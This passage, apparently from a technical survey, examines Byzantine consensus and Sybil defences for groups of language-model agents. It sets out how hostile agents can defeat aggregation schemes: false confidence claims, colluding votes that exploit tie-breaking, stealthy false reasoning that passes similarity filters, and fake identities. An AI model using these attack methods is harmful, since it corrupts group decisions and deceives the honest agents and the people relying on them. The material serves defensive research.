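So far every member could reach every other, but in a large population each agent may exchange messages with only a few neighbours. Members of such a network commonly reach agreement by repeatedly replacing their own number with an average of it and their neighbours' numbers. One member can defeat this by never changing its number, since the others gradually drift to that number.

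LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a filter that prevents this. It belongs to a family called mean-subsequence-reduced algorithms, which go back to the 1980s. In each round, a member does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values larger than its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the smallest of the values below its own.
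3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

F is the number of hostile members the filter is set to withstand. Older versions always dropped the F highest and F lowest values, which could include the member's own, the only value it knows to be honest. The filter needs no map of the network. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to language-model agents.

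Whether dropping suspicious values works depends on who is connected to whom, and having many links is not enough. For example, eight honest members could form two groups of four, with each member linked to everyone in its own group and to exactly two members of the other. One group starts at 10, the other at 20, and F is 2. Each member sees two values that differ from its own and drops them as suspicious, so no member ever changes its value. This happens even though the network is well connected by the usual measure, since an attacker would have to remove five members to split it.

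The network needs a property called robustness, which Zhang and Sundaram (2011) introduced in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*. A set of members is r-reachable if at least one of them has r or more neighbours outside the set. A network is r-robust if, for every pair of non-empty sets with no members in common, at least one set is r-reachable. However the members of a sufficiently robust network split into camps, someone in one of the camps hears from too many outsiders for the filter to remove them all. In the example, nobody hears from more than two members of the other group, so the network isn't 3-robust, which it would need to be for F = 2.

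A stricter version counts how many members are in that position. A network is (r, s)-robust if, for every such pair of sets, either all members of at least one set have r or more neighbours outside their own set, or at least s members across the two sets do.

LeBlanc and colleagues distinguish two bounds on the number of hostile members. The F-total model allows at most F in the whole network. The F-local model allows at most F among the neighbours of any honest member, so the total may be much larger. They call a hostile member "malicious" if it sends the same value to all its neighbours, as it must when it broadcasts, and "Byzantine" if it may send different values. For a fixed network whose members update in step, the conditions for honest members to converge on one value within their starting range are as follows.

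| Hostile members | Bound | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | F-total | The network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust (necessary and sufficient) |
| Malicious | F-local | (2F + 1)-robust is sufficient, (F + 1)-robust is necessary |
| Byzantine | F-total or F-local | The network formed by the honest members alone is (F + 1)-robust (necessary and sufficient) |

Some 2F-robust networks fail, so the gap in the second row is real. The third row is awkward to apply because a designer doesn't know in advance which members will be honest. Making the whole network (2F + 1)-robust solves this. Removing the hostile members takes at most F neighbours from each honest member, so the honest part remains (F + 1)-robust.

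For fully connected networks, these conditions give the same bound as the Byzantine generals problem. A fully connected group of m members is ⌈m/2⌉-robust, the highest robustness possible for a network of that size. If F of n fully connected members are Byzantine, the n − F honest ones form an (F + 1)-robust network only if n − F ≥ 2F + 1, which again means n ≥ 3F + 1.

Robust networks can be sparse. A network that starts as a small (r, s)-robust group stays (r, s)-robust as it grows if every newcomer gets incoming links from at least r + s − 1 existing members. Three links per newcomer are enough to withstand one malicious member anywhere in the network, and ten malicious members require 21. Checking whether an existing network is robust is much harder, because the definition covers every pair of sets of members, and LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient way to do it.

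In a simulation with 14 members, the best-connected one was malicious. Under plain averaging, it pulled the group's values outside the honest range of 0 to 1. The filter kept everyone inside that range, but the attacker could still choose the final value within it by picking a number and sticking to it.

### Letting a random committee decide

Sparse links suit numbers that can converge gradually, but a decision such as whether to make a payment needs a definite answer, and getting one from a large group takes many messages. In PBFT, a group of n members sends 2n(n − 1) messages among themselves for each request when nothing goes wrong, which is 24 messages for four members, 19,800 for 100 and almost two million for 1,000. Better engineering can reduce the count, but any protocol that makes no random choices still needs communication that grows at least with the square of n in the worst case,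 an old result that Civit, Dzulfikar and colleagues (2023) use in *Byzantine consensus is Θ(n²)*.

A large population can instead draw a committee at random and let it decide for everyone. The risk is an unlucky draw. A committee of 100 running a protocol with the 3f + 1 bound can tolerate 33 hostile members, so it fails if it contains 34 or more. If 20% of a very large population is hostile, the expected number is 20, and the chance of 34 or more is

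Σ C(100, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(100 − k), for k from 34 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 100. The sum is about 0.00074, or one draw in 1,360. That may be fine for a single decision, but a system that drew a new committee every minute would get a bad one about once a day.

| Hostile share of the population | Committee of 100 | Committee of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.074% | 0.0005% |
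| 25% | 2.8% | 0.44% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% |

When 20% of the population is hostile, doubling the committee stretches the time between bad draws from a day to about four months. At 30%, doubling barely helps because the hostile share is so close to the one-third limit. Committees therefore need a population whose hostile share is well below that limit. Algorand's *Security Model*, for a digital currency that uses such committees, assumes that honest users hold at least 80% of the money taking part, and notes that a lower share would require larger committees.

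The calculation assumes that hostile members can't influence the draw and that nobody turns hostile because of it. An adaptive attacker could wait for the names and then go after those 100 members, which is far easier than subverting a third of the population. To prevent this, Algorand has each user run the lottery privately. A winner's message includes proof that they won, so the attacker learns who is on the committee only after they have sent their messages.

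### What the proofs assume

All these results assume a maximum number of faulty members, which someone has to set. PBFT doesn't measure how many members are hostile, and a group of four with two liars may run normally until the liars act. Castro and Liskov warn that replication helps little when members tend to fail together, as identical copies of a model may. They recommend that members have different administrators, locations and software.

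The proofs also assume the list of members is known. In PBFT, every member knows the others' keys and counts one vote per key. An attacker with many Sybil identities would get many votes, so open systems have to weight votes by a scarce resource, such as money in Algorand or computing effort in Bitcoin's proof of work.

Finally, a voter must be able to recognise a correct reply. PBFT clients look for f + 1 identical results, which works because the copies are deterministic, meaning the same requests in the same order always produce the same output. But two honest language-model agents can give the same correct answer in different words, or different answers to a question of judgement, and a program that looks for exact matches would count them as disagreeing. Even identical replies may be wrong if they rest on the same false information. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a faulty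 radar. Their method can ensure that every processor uses the same reading, but not that the reading is true, so they recommend using more than one radar.

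## Do voting guarantees hold for language-model agents?

If the platform asks language-model agents for a plain yes or no, it can count their votes without having to compare different wordings, but it loses their reasons. Honest agents are still sometimes wrong, and they can still change their minds after reading what other agents write.

Mistakes by honest agents count towards the fault bound, which is two for a group of seven. If each agent independently gets 20% of questions wrong, three or more of the seven will be wrong on about 15% of questions, even without an attacker.

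Persuasion makes it hard to tell when a vote is over. In Paxos, a value that a majority of servers has accepted stays accepted. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of three agents that answer a mathematical problem with 17, 17 and 13. Agents often revise their answers after reading one another's reasoning, so the majority for 17 may be gone a round later. Agents took about two rounds to settle on answers to school mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and 4.1 on average for competition problems. Stopping at the first majority may mean accepting a mistake that the third agent was about to correct, but waiting gives a hostile member more chances to argue.

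Averaging has a similar weakness. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) treats an agent's credence, the probability it gives to a claim, as the number that neighbours average. The classical proofs require an agent's new credence to lie between its old one and its neighbour's. If an agent at 0.6 hears from one at 0.7 and jumps to 0.9, the proof that the group will converge within its starting range no longer applies.

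### Does the theory still apply?

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls the classical guarantees "inapplicable" to networks of language-model agents. Chu argues that the proofs assume deterministic and verifiable behaviour, while language models are random and opaque. Agents may also turn hostile gradually, and the number of hostile agents can grow as one compromised agent infects others.

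*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system built largely from classical parts. Worker agents answer a question in parallel, and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria, such as factual errors and faulty logic. The evaluators exchange scores through a broadcast protocol that stops any of them from sending different scores to different evaluators. Each evaluator then combines the scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the sets of scores, which extends the ordinary median to several criteria. Chu credits the paper with a proof that language-model agents need new verification methods that no classical protocol provides, but it contains no such proof.

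In one example with eight honest evaluators, DecentLLMs still chose a correct answer when six Byzantine evaluators joined them, the most its assumptions allow. With seven, it chose the attacker's answer, although honest evaluators were still a majority of the 15. The honest evaluators' scores for one wrong answer ranged from 17 to 94 out of 100, and such wide disagreement makes it easier for Byzantine evaluators to shift the median.

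Chu's objection about determinism applies to PBFT's check for identical results, but not to every use of voting. The Byzantine generals start with different opinions, and their method only has to give the loyal generals the same list of those opinions. Agents can form their opinions by any method, as long as ordinary deterministic software collects and counts them. The classical protocols also don't need to verify anyone's reasoning, because they assume that a Byzantine member may do anything.

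Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested what happens without such software. They asked language-model agents, some of them adversarial, to reach agreement by exchanging messages. The agents could fail even where the theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists, and neither adding rounds nor changing the models' level of randomness fixed this. Adding classical filters improved agreement by an amount that depended on how robust the network already was. The existence of a suitable algorithm is no reason to expect agents to follow it just because they were asked to agree.

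With a suitable protocol, a guarantee about verdicts carries over to language-model agents. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu and Ounis (2026) had ten agents, two of them Byzantine, give verdicts on 50 claims. A verdict needed signatures from 2f + 1 = 5 agents, where f is the maximum number of hostile agents, here two. Xu and Ounis prove that if the winning verdict leads the runner-up by more than f votes, it is also the most common verdict among the honest agents, because removing at most f hostile votes can't overturn a lead of more than f.

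Requiring a lead of three votes left more claims undecided. The group reached a verdict on 72% of the claims, compared with 88% when a lead of one was enough. When the attackers could read the honest answers before voting, the group reached a verdict on 64% of the claims with a required lead of three and 92% with a required lead of one. None of these verdicts went against the honest agents' most common view, but only the lead of three guarantees this.

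An earlier version of the protocol did not check the winning margin on its main path, and Xu and Ounis found that two attackers could exploit this. On one claim, the honest agents voted five to three for "insufficient evidence". Both attackers voted "support", which tied the vote at five each, and the published tie-breaking rule favoured "support". The protocol then issued a valid certificate for the honest minority's answer. This did not contradict the protocol's theorems, because none of them covered this case.

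The objection about a growing number of attackers is harder to answer. The periodic repairs that Castro and Liskov recommend for servers help only if they happen faster than the infection spreads. If agents read one another's arguments before they vote, that reading can spread the infection.

Even with the number of attackers fixed, the guarantee is only that verdicts agree with the honest agents, who may be wrong. Several newer methods try to improve on this by using the agents' ability to judge whether an answer is good, which classical servers lack.

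### Trusting an agent's confidence

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its CP-WBFT method works with six faulty agents out of seven. Each agent attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to its answer and switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. If the operator can read a model's internal activity, a small classifier can estimate the confidence from that instead.

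The faulty agents in these tests were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo grouped with the stronger GPT-4o-mini, rather than agents trying to deceive the others. Each task had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because strong models did well on them and weak models did badly. In a fully connected network, the version that asks agents for their confidence raised average accuracy from 70% to 90% on school mathematics, and from 26% to 30% on a test of whether agents respond appropriately to safe and unsafe requests. The version that reads the models' internals reached 100% on both.

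The results suggest that confidence can pick out one competent agent among six weak ones. They don't contradict the classical limit of just under one third, which covers members that may send anything, including a false confidence. Under this rule, one agent that claims a confidence of 1.0 in a wrong answer beats six that give the right answer and honestly report 0.9.

### Letting each agent do its own scoring

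Lee and colleagues tried that lie against CP-WBFT and designed a method that ignores it. Self-Anchored Consensus adapts the filter from the previous section, which discards extreme numbers, to written answers:

1. Each agent answers the question and asks its own model how likely the answer is to be correct, which gives a score between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores the answers it receives in the same way. Whatever confidence the senders claim has no effect.
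3. Among the answers that scored below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It gives its model the question, its current answer and the surviving answers with their scores, and asks for a revised answer, which may be the same as before. It then scores the result.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds. Each agent makes one model call for its first answer and two per round, one to score all its neighbours together and one to revise, so n agents make n(1 + 2T) calls. Seven agents that talk for six rounds make 91 calls, whereas a single vote takes seven.

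The network has to be (F + 1)-robust, and no agent may have more than F Byzantine neighbours. Lee and colleagues count both adversaries and weak models that make honest mistakes as Byzantine. Under these conditions, every answer that passes an agent's filter scores at least as high as the lowest score the agent gave to any reliable member, itself included. Suppose a Byzantine answer passes with a score below the agent's own. The agent must then have discarded F answers that scored no higher than that one. At most F of its neighbours are Byzantine, and the answer from one of them passed, so at least one discarded answer came from a reliable neighbour. The robustness condition also ensures that at least one agent's answers can still reach everyone after the filtering.

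A fully connected group of seven meets the condition for F = 3, although under the Byzantine generals bound it could tolerate only two traitors. The two results are compatible because Self-Anchored Consensus doesn't guarantee that the honest agents will agree or that they will be right. A false answer passes the filter if the agents' own models score it highly. An overconfident agent can also give its neighbours' correct answers low scores and keep its own wrong one.

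The table gives the average accuracy of all seven agents, hostile ones included, before and after six rounds in a fully connected network.

| Questions | Hostile members | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, 30 questions (GPT-5 and GPT-4o) | 1 of 7 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| MATH-500 (small Qwen models) | 1 of 7 | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| AIME 2025 (small Qwen models) | 1 of 7 | 61.9% → 0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
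| HMMT-25 (GPT-5.6-sol) | 3 of 7 | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

The evidence that a single liar makes CP-WBFT collapse is convincing, since it happened with every set of models. The case for Self-Anchored Consensus is weaker. Most of the tests had only one adversary in seven, though Lee and colleagues also tried two and three on 30 mathematics problems, where the honest majority was still right at least 83% of the time. Every adversary sent a weaker model's answers with a claimed confidence of 1.0, an attack that exploits a weakness only CP-WBFT has. The experiments don't include an adaptive attacker, which would ignore the confidence figure and write a wrong answer that other models score highly.

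The HMMT-25 result also raises the question of whether the agents should have discussed their answers at all. The four honest agents answered every question correctly at the start, so an immediate majority vote would have been right every time, but after six rounds of discussion the majority was right on only 93% of the questions. Discussion may help weaker models more. On MATH-500, the stronger Qwen agents started at 68% accuracy and the group's final majority reached 74%, though an immediate vote might have achieved some of that gain.

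### Picking the answer that resembles the others

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, propose SecMAS, an aggregation rule that needs neither confidence nor discussion. In their setting, a manager agent gives the same subtask to a group of agents and has to choose one of their answers. SecMAS first applies an embedding model to each answer, which turns the text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

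SecMAS scores each answer by adding up its similarity to the m − f − 2 answers most like it, where m is the number of agents and f is the maximum number of malicious ones. The answer with the highest score wins. With ten agents and f = 2, each answer is compared with its six nearest. If any two honest answers have a similarity of 0.9, an honest answer scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. Two colluding agents can send identical texts to give each other a perfect match, but their other five matches must be with honest answers. If those similarities are 0.6, a malicious answer scores 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.0 and loses.

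In this example, the honest answers would still beat four colluders by 5.1 to 4.8, but five colluders would win by 5.2 to 4.8. The rule depends on most of the group being honest and on honest answers resembling one another.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. They assume that honest answers usually lie close to the correct one. If every honest answer has a similarity of more than 1 − ε to the correct answer, then the chosen answer has a similarity of more than

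1 − C²ε, where C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)).

The formula holds only when m > 2f + 1. For m = 10 and f = 2, C² is about 10.2, so the guarantee is rather loose.

| Honest answers' similarity to the correct one is above | Chosen answer's similarity is above |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | −0.02 |

At 0.90 the guarantee is practically useless. Wang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how closely the chosen answer can resemble an answer the attacker wants, but that limit likewise loosens as the honest answers differ more from one another.

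SecMAS did far better in tests than its formula guarantees. Wang and colleagues wrote 500 tasks in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, and made two of ten agents malicious. The attacker repeatedly tested its answers on a copy of the system and revised them. Its success rate reached 100% in some settings against the other rules, which included CP-WBFT and DecentLLMs, but was close to zero against SecMAS, even when the attacker knew the rule, the manager's model and all the honest answers. This is much stronger evidence than the tests of Self-Anchored Consensus provide, because the attacker could adapt. But SecMAS had the correct value of f, the manager was honest, and every task had a reference answer for the honest agents to converge on.

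Xu and Ounis found that filtering answers by similarity works badly against attackers who give the same verdict as the honest agents and change only the reasoning. Their filter accepted answers within an angle of 37° of a central one, but a tenth of honest explanations lay more than 57° from the centre. The attackers needed to change their explanations by less than the honest ones differed from each other. In a pilot with 40 attacks, 90% of the stealthiest ones fell inside the limit.

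The two findings are compatible. To defeat SecMAS, an attacker has to get a wrong answer chosen, which usually means writing something quite different from what honest agents write. A false reason for a correct verdict can be much closer to what they write. Such a false reason matters if someone later relies on it, for example a moderator who bans a seller because of the evidence in a fraud warning.

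In a pilot by Xu and Ounis with only eight tasks, a stricter answer format made the filter workable because honest answers varied about twenty times less while the attacks stood out as much as before. In a larger test with 200 attacks, a simple comparison of wording caught between 38% and 80% of them while rejecting 5% of honest answers. An embedding model caught at most 8%. Unlike the embedding model, the comparison of wording also gives exactly the same result on every machine, which members without a trusted manager need in order to sign the same decision.

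### A hundred copies are not a hundred voters

All these methods work best if honest agents make different mistakes. Copies of one model often make the same ones.

The effect is easiest to calculate for averages. Suppose that n agents estimate a price, that each estimate has an error with variance v, and that any two errors have a correlation of r. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are always the same. The variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of k independent estimates would have a variance of v/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

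k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Agents (n) | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

When the correlation r between agents is 0.2, 100 agents are equivalent to about five independent ones, and adding another 900 hardly changes that because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

The formula is only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes, but shared errors do the same kind of damage there. Suppose 11 agents are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If half of each agent's errors instead come from trick questions that fool every copy of the model, the majority is wrong at least 5% of the time, however many copies vote.

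An attacker also benefits when honest agents make the same mistake. If two of ten agents are hostile and four of the eight honest ones choose the same wrong answer, the hostile agents can give it six of the ten votes by choosing it too. SecMAS would be no safer than a vote here, because copies that make the same mistake are also likely to describe it in similar words.

Anthropic has observed how alike such copies can be. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that chose the same branch name, several agents in more than one run of a writing workshop titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", without any guidance on the subject. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer (a program for drawing realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, yet those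 with similar projects ran into similar failures.

None of this gives a value for r, since picking the same name isn't a mistake. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on models from different companies. But it expects many agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would.

Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, come closer to measuring shared errors. Using six open models, they gave mathematics questions to groups of up to 25 agents and took a vote. They added typing errors or stray punctuation to some questions. Voting raised accuracy, mostly as groups grew from one agent to five, with little further gain beyond about ten. The accuracy gap between clean and altered questions remained at every group size. This would be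 expected if the same typing errors confused most of the agents, though the experiment altered the questions and had no hostile members.

### Does mixing models help?

The obvious remedy is to build the group from different model families. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a family and 0.1 between families. Then 100 agents from one family are equivalent to 2.0 independent agents, four agents from different families are equivalent to 3.1, and 100 agents split evenly among those four families are equivalent to 4.9.

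It is much less clear how much real errors differ between model families. In the DecentLLMs example, the eight honest evaluators were models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. Five of them, including at least one from each company, gave the same wrong answer a score of 82 or more, and it ranked above two correct answers. This is only one question, but it shows that models from different companies can be fooled by the same wrong answer, which isn't surprising because they learn from much of the same text.

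Mixing model families may do more against attacks than against honest mistakes. Chu recommends it because a message that subverts one family may not work on another, but gives no figures. The Microsoft Research market experiment offers some support, since prompt injections that worked on GPT-4o had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wang and colleagues drew their agents at random from six models in four families, so their low attack success rates may not hold for ten copies of one model.

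If an attack can turn a whole family at once, the design must tolerate at least as many faulty members as the largest family contains. A group divided equally among three families can lose one and still have an honest majority, which is enough if a trusted platform counts the votes. If the members have to reach agreement among themselves, fewer than a third of them can be faulty, so the group needs at least four families of equal size. With 100 agents in four equal families, the group can lose one family and still tolerate eight more Byzantine members.

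A mixed group may also have to include weaker models. In one test by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini solved about 80% of the mathematics problems on its own and GPT-3.5-turbo about 25%. Adding GPT-3.5-turbo to a group of GPT-4o-mini agents would introduce more wrong answers than the benefit of independent errors could offset. The operator also needs to know which model each agent runs on. This is easy in a company's own team but hard to check in an open population.

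## What if one attacker can pose as many members?

The bounds in the last two sections limit how many members may be hostile, and they all assume that each member is a separate party. If anyone can register as many agents as they like, an attacker can keep adding Sybil identities until it has enough votes. (The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.)

An attacker needs hx/(1 − x) fake members to make up a share x of a group that also has h honest members. If there are 100 honest members, 50 fake ones are enough to make up a third of the group, and 100 are enough to make up half.

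| Design | Hostile share that breaks it | Fake members needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random committees that assume 80% honesty | More than 20% | 26 |
| Agreement by exchanging messages (n ≥ 3f + 1) | One third | 50 |
| Majority vote with a trusted counter | One half | 100 to block a decision, 101 to win |

The forum that pins a warning after 11 confirmations is even weaker, since 11 fake members can pin any warning they like. A larger honest population doesn't help much. With 10,000 honest members, the attacker needs 5,000 fakes to reach one third, and a short program can register them. The average human owner on Moltbook had about 88 agents, more than the 50 needed to break the one-third bound in a group with 100 honest members.

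### Why members can't sort it out themselves

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked whether the members of a network could recognise fake members without outside help. A member can learn about strangers from a trusted authority, its own tests, or other members. Douceur assumed unusually favourable conditions, in which every message arrives within a known time and nobody can flood the network. Fakes that get through under those conditions would also get through on the real internet.

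To show that two identities belong to different machines, a member has to give each of them a task that one machine couldn't do twice in the time allowed, such as a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with 50 times that member's computing power can pass as 50 members. Everyone must also take the test at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can use one machine to pass it under any number of names, one after another.

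Relying on other members' word gives attackers further openings. Suppose members accept any newcomer for whom ten accepted members vouch. Ten colluding attackers can then vouch for as many fakes as they like, and so can one attacker with eleven times the weakest member's resources. If the honest members don't coordinate their tests, even an attacker with a single weak machine can approach them ten at a time, using a different name with each group. Among 100 honest members, that attacker gets ten identities, each vouched for by ten honest members.

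If each hostile party can pass as g members, a design that tolerates a fraction φ of hostile identities tolerates only φ/g of hostile parties, by Douceur's estimate. With φ at one third and g at 10, that is about 3%. (The exact figure is nearer 5%, because the fakes also enlarge the total.)

Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless all members have nearly the same resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and the number of members required to vouch for an identity exceeds the number of faulty members in the whole system. No large open system meets these conditions. Agents in the same market may run on anything from a phone to a data centre, and they join at different times.

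The argument rules out reliably telling parties apart without an authority, but an open system still has options. It can accept an authority, stop giving each member an equal vote, or settle for making fake members harder to create.

### An authority that issues identities

The most direct remedy is an authority that gives each party exactly one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, only this approach could eliminate the attack, but Douceur offered no method for ensuring that nobody gets two identities. In practice someone has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is expensive and slow for a large system. The authority also has to discover and cancel lost or stolen identities.

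Some systems depend on an authority that their designers paid little attention to. CFS, a storage system from 2001, identified each machine partly by its internet address, so it relied on the organisations that hand out addresses. Douceur pointed out that an unrelated proposal, a privacy feature for internet addresses, would remove much of CFS's protection against fake identities. An agent platform where members register with a phone number depends on phone companies in the same way.

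A strong authority is also a risk. *Scaling Trust* (2026), a research plan from the British government funding agency ARIA, warns that when agents interact through a shared platform that controls identity, rules and fees, the platform becomes a single point of control that can see everything. A hostile or compromised authority could also create as many members of its own as it wanted.

### Linking agents to their principals

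Verifying each principal and letting all of its agents share one vote is more practical than limiting each principal to one agent, because one company may have good reasons to run a thousand. With a shared vote, an attacker with 50 agents in the example with 100 honest members would have one vote out of 101.

To stop one attacker from posing as many members, a platform needs to know which agents have the same principal, as well as whether each agent's credential is valid. The threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes a swarm of agents whose identities are all individually valid, so a platform that checked them one by one would find nothing wrong.

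*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes to tie each agent's identity to a person or company that has passed an identity check. The agent uses a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that the check took place without revealing the details. The attacker then needs another verified person or company for each extra voter. This makes the attack harder, but the attacker could still set up shell companies or buy accounts from people who have already passed the check.

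Standards for agent identity are still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) sets out plans for a project by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The project would adapt existing standards for logins and permissions so that a company can identify its agents, link them to specific users and log what they do. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). But the project's first phase leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, where Sybil identities are most likely to come from.

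NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) explains that agents belonging to the public are harder to deal with because a business has little or no control over how its customers' agents identify themselves. Many people give an agent their own password, and the business may be unable to tell the agent from the person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is looking for ways to give agents their own credentials, tied to a user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

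The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) presents Know Your Agent, an open framework for verifying agents that is meant to work across the different protocols they use. In *Agents are going rogue*, McConvey (2026) reports that GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, is also building ways to verify agents. These efforts may produce a common way to prove who is behind an agent, but a platform would still have to decide how many votes each principal gets.

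Linking agents to people also reduces privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes someone who asks an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping secret from their employer. Anyone who could connect the agent's activities to its user would learn far more than which airline websites the user had visited. Flanagan adds that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it.

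The same is true of preventing Sybil attacks. A platform needs to know whether two of its agents have the same principal, but not who that principal is. Giving each principal a pseudonym that stays the same within one platform but differs between platforms would be enough for counting votes, and would make it harder for companies to combine their records.

Even a perfect link between an agent and its principal doesn't show who currently controls the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker can gain extra voices by compromising other parties' agents instead of registering new ones. Those agents keep their genuine credentials, so a count by principal would treat them as independent.

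### Votes that cost something

A system can weight votes by something hard to fake, rather than counting members, so that it doesn't need to find out who is behind each one. Bitcoin uses computing power. Its participants compete to add the next batch of payments to a shared record by solving a puzzle, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to the computing power it uses. Dividing one computer's power among 1,000 names leaves the overall chance unchanged. The contest restarts with each batch, so having solved an earlier puzzle gives no advantage. This avoids the weakness that Douceur found in admission tests, where an attacker could reuse the same machine for every new identity.

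This method is called proof of work. Under proof of stake, each member's vote counts in proportion to the money it deposits, and many systems confiscate part of a member's deposit if they catch it cheating. If 100 honest agents deposit $10 each, an attacker needs $500 to hold one third of the total and $1,000 to hold half, whether it registers one agent or a million.

An attack cost of $500 may be enough to protect a vote on a $50 sale, but probably not one on a $10,000 payment. The attacker may also get its deposit back, so the attack could cost much less. Honest members also have to pay for electricity or tie up money they could use for something else. And a rich company could outvote everyone without creating any fake identities. Weighting votes by money makes some sense for a payment system, where the largest holders have the most to lose if it fails. In a vote on whether a seller lied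 about a coat, it would give the most influence to the richest members, who may know nothing about the sale.

### Looking at who is linked to whom

A third approach uses the links between members, such as friendships or past dealings. An attacker can create any number of fake members and link them to each other, but each link to an honest member requires that member's consent. A large group of fakes may therefore have only a few links to honest members.

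Suppose that each of 100 honest members has ten links to other honest members, and the fakes have five links to honest members in total. A walk that starts at an honest member and follows links at random has about a 0.5% chance of reaching a fake at each step, so a ten-step walk stays among honest members about 95% of the time. This figure does not depend on the number of fakes. SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), two designs by Haifeng Yu and colleagues, use such walks to limit how many fakes an honest member accepts for each link the attacker has obtained to honest members.

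The designs were meant for networks in which a link represents trust between two people, but agents may be much less careful about whom they deal with. If the fakes had 200 links to honest members, 84% of the ten-step walks would reach them. An honest group with few outside links, such as the agents of a small company that has just joined, could also look like a group of fakes.

| Remedy | How it limits fake members | Cost | Main weakness |
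|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing authority | Each party gets one identity | Checking every applicant, often by hand | Mistakes, stolen identities and too much power in one place |
| Verified link to the principal | All of a principal's agents share one vote | Checking every principal, with some loss of privacy | Shell companies, bought accounts and hijacked agents |
| Proof of work or stake | Votes depend on computing power or money | Electricity or locked-up deposits, for honest members too | A rich attacker can buy enough votes |
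| Social graph | Groups with few links to honest members count for little | Collecting and protecting a map of relationships | Agents that readily accept links from strangers |

For an open population of agents, the verified link looks the most promising because it helps establish how many separate parties are taking part, which is what matters here. It works best when the cost per principal is high enough that setting up a shell company isn't worthwhile.

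### Reputation as a partial remedy

Reputation systems let newcomers in but give them little influence until they have earned it. In EigenTrust, a well-known design for file-sharing networks, members also judge one another's judgement. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, calculate trust as follows:

1. Each member subtracts its bad dealings with every other member from its good ones, and replaces negative results with zero.
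2. It divides these scores by their total, so that they add up to 1. Without this step, hostile members could give their friends a million points.
3. All trust starts with a few pre-trusted members, such as the network's designers. In each round, every member passes its trust on to others in proportion to its scores.
4. A fixed share of all trust, a, goes back to the pre-trusted members in every round.

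In symbols, the rule is

t(k + 1) = (1 − a) Cᵀ t(k) + a p,

where t(k) lists everyone's trust after k rounds, C is the table of scores and p divides a weight of 1 among the pre-trusted members. The rounds continue until the values stop changing, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 members.

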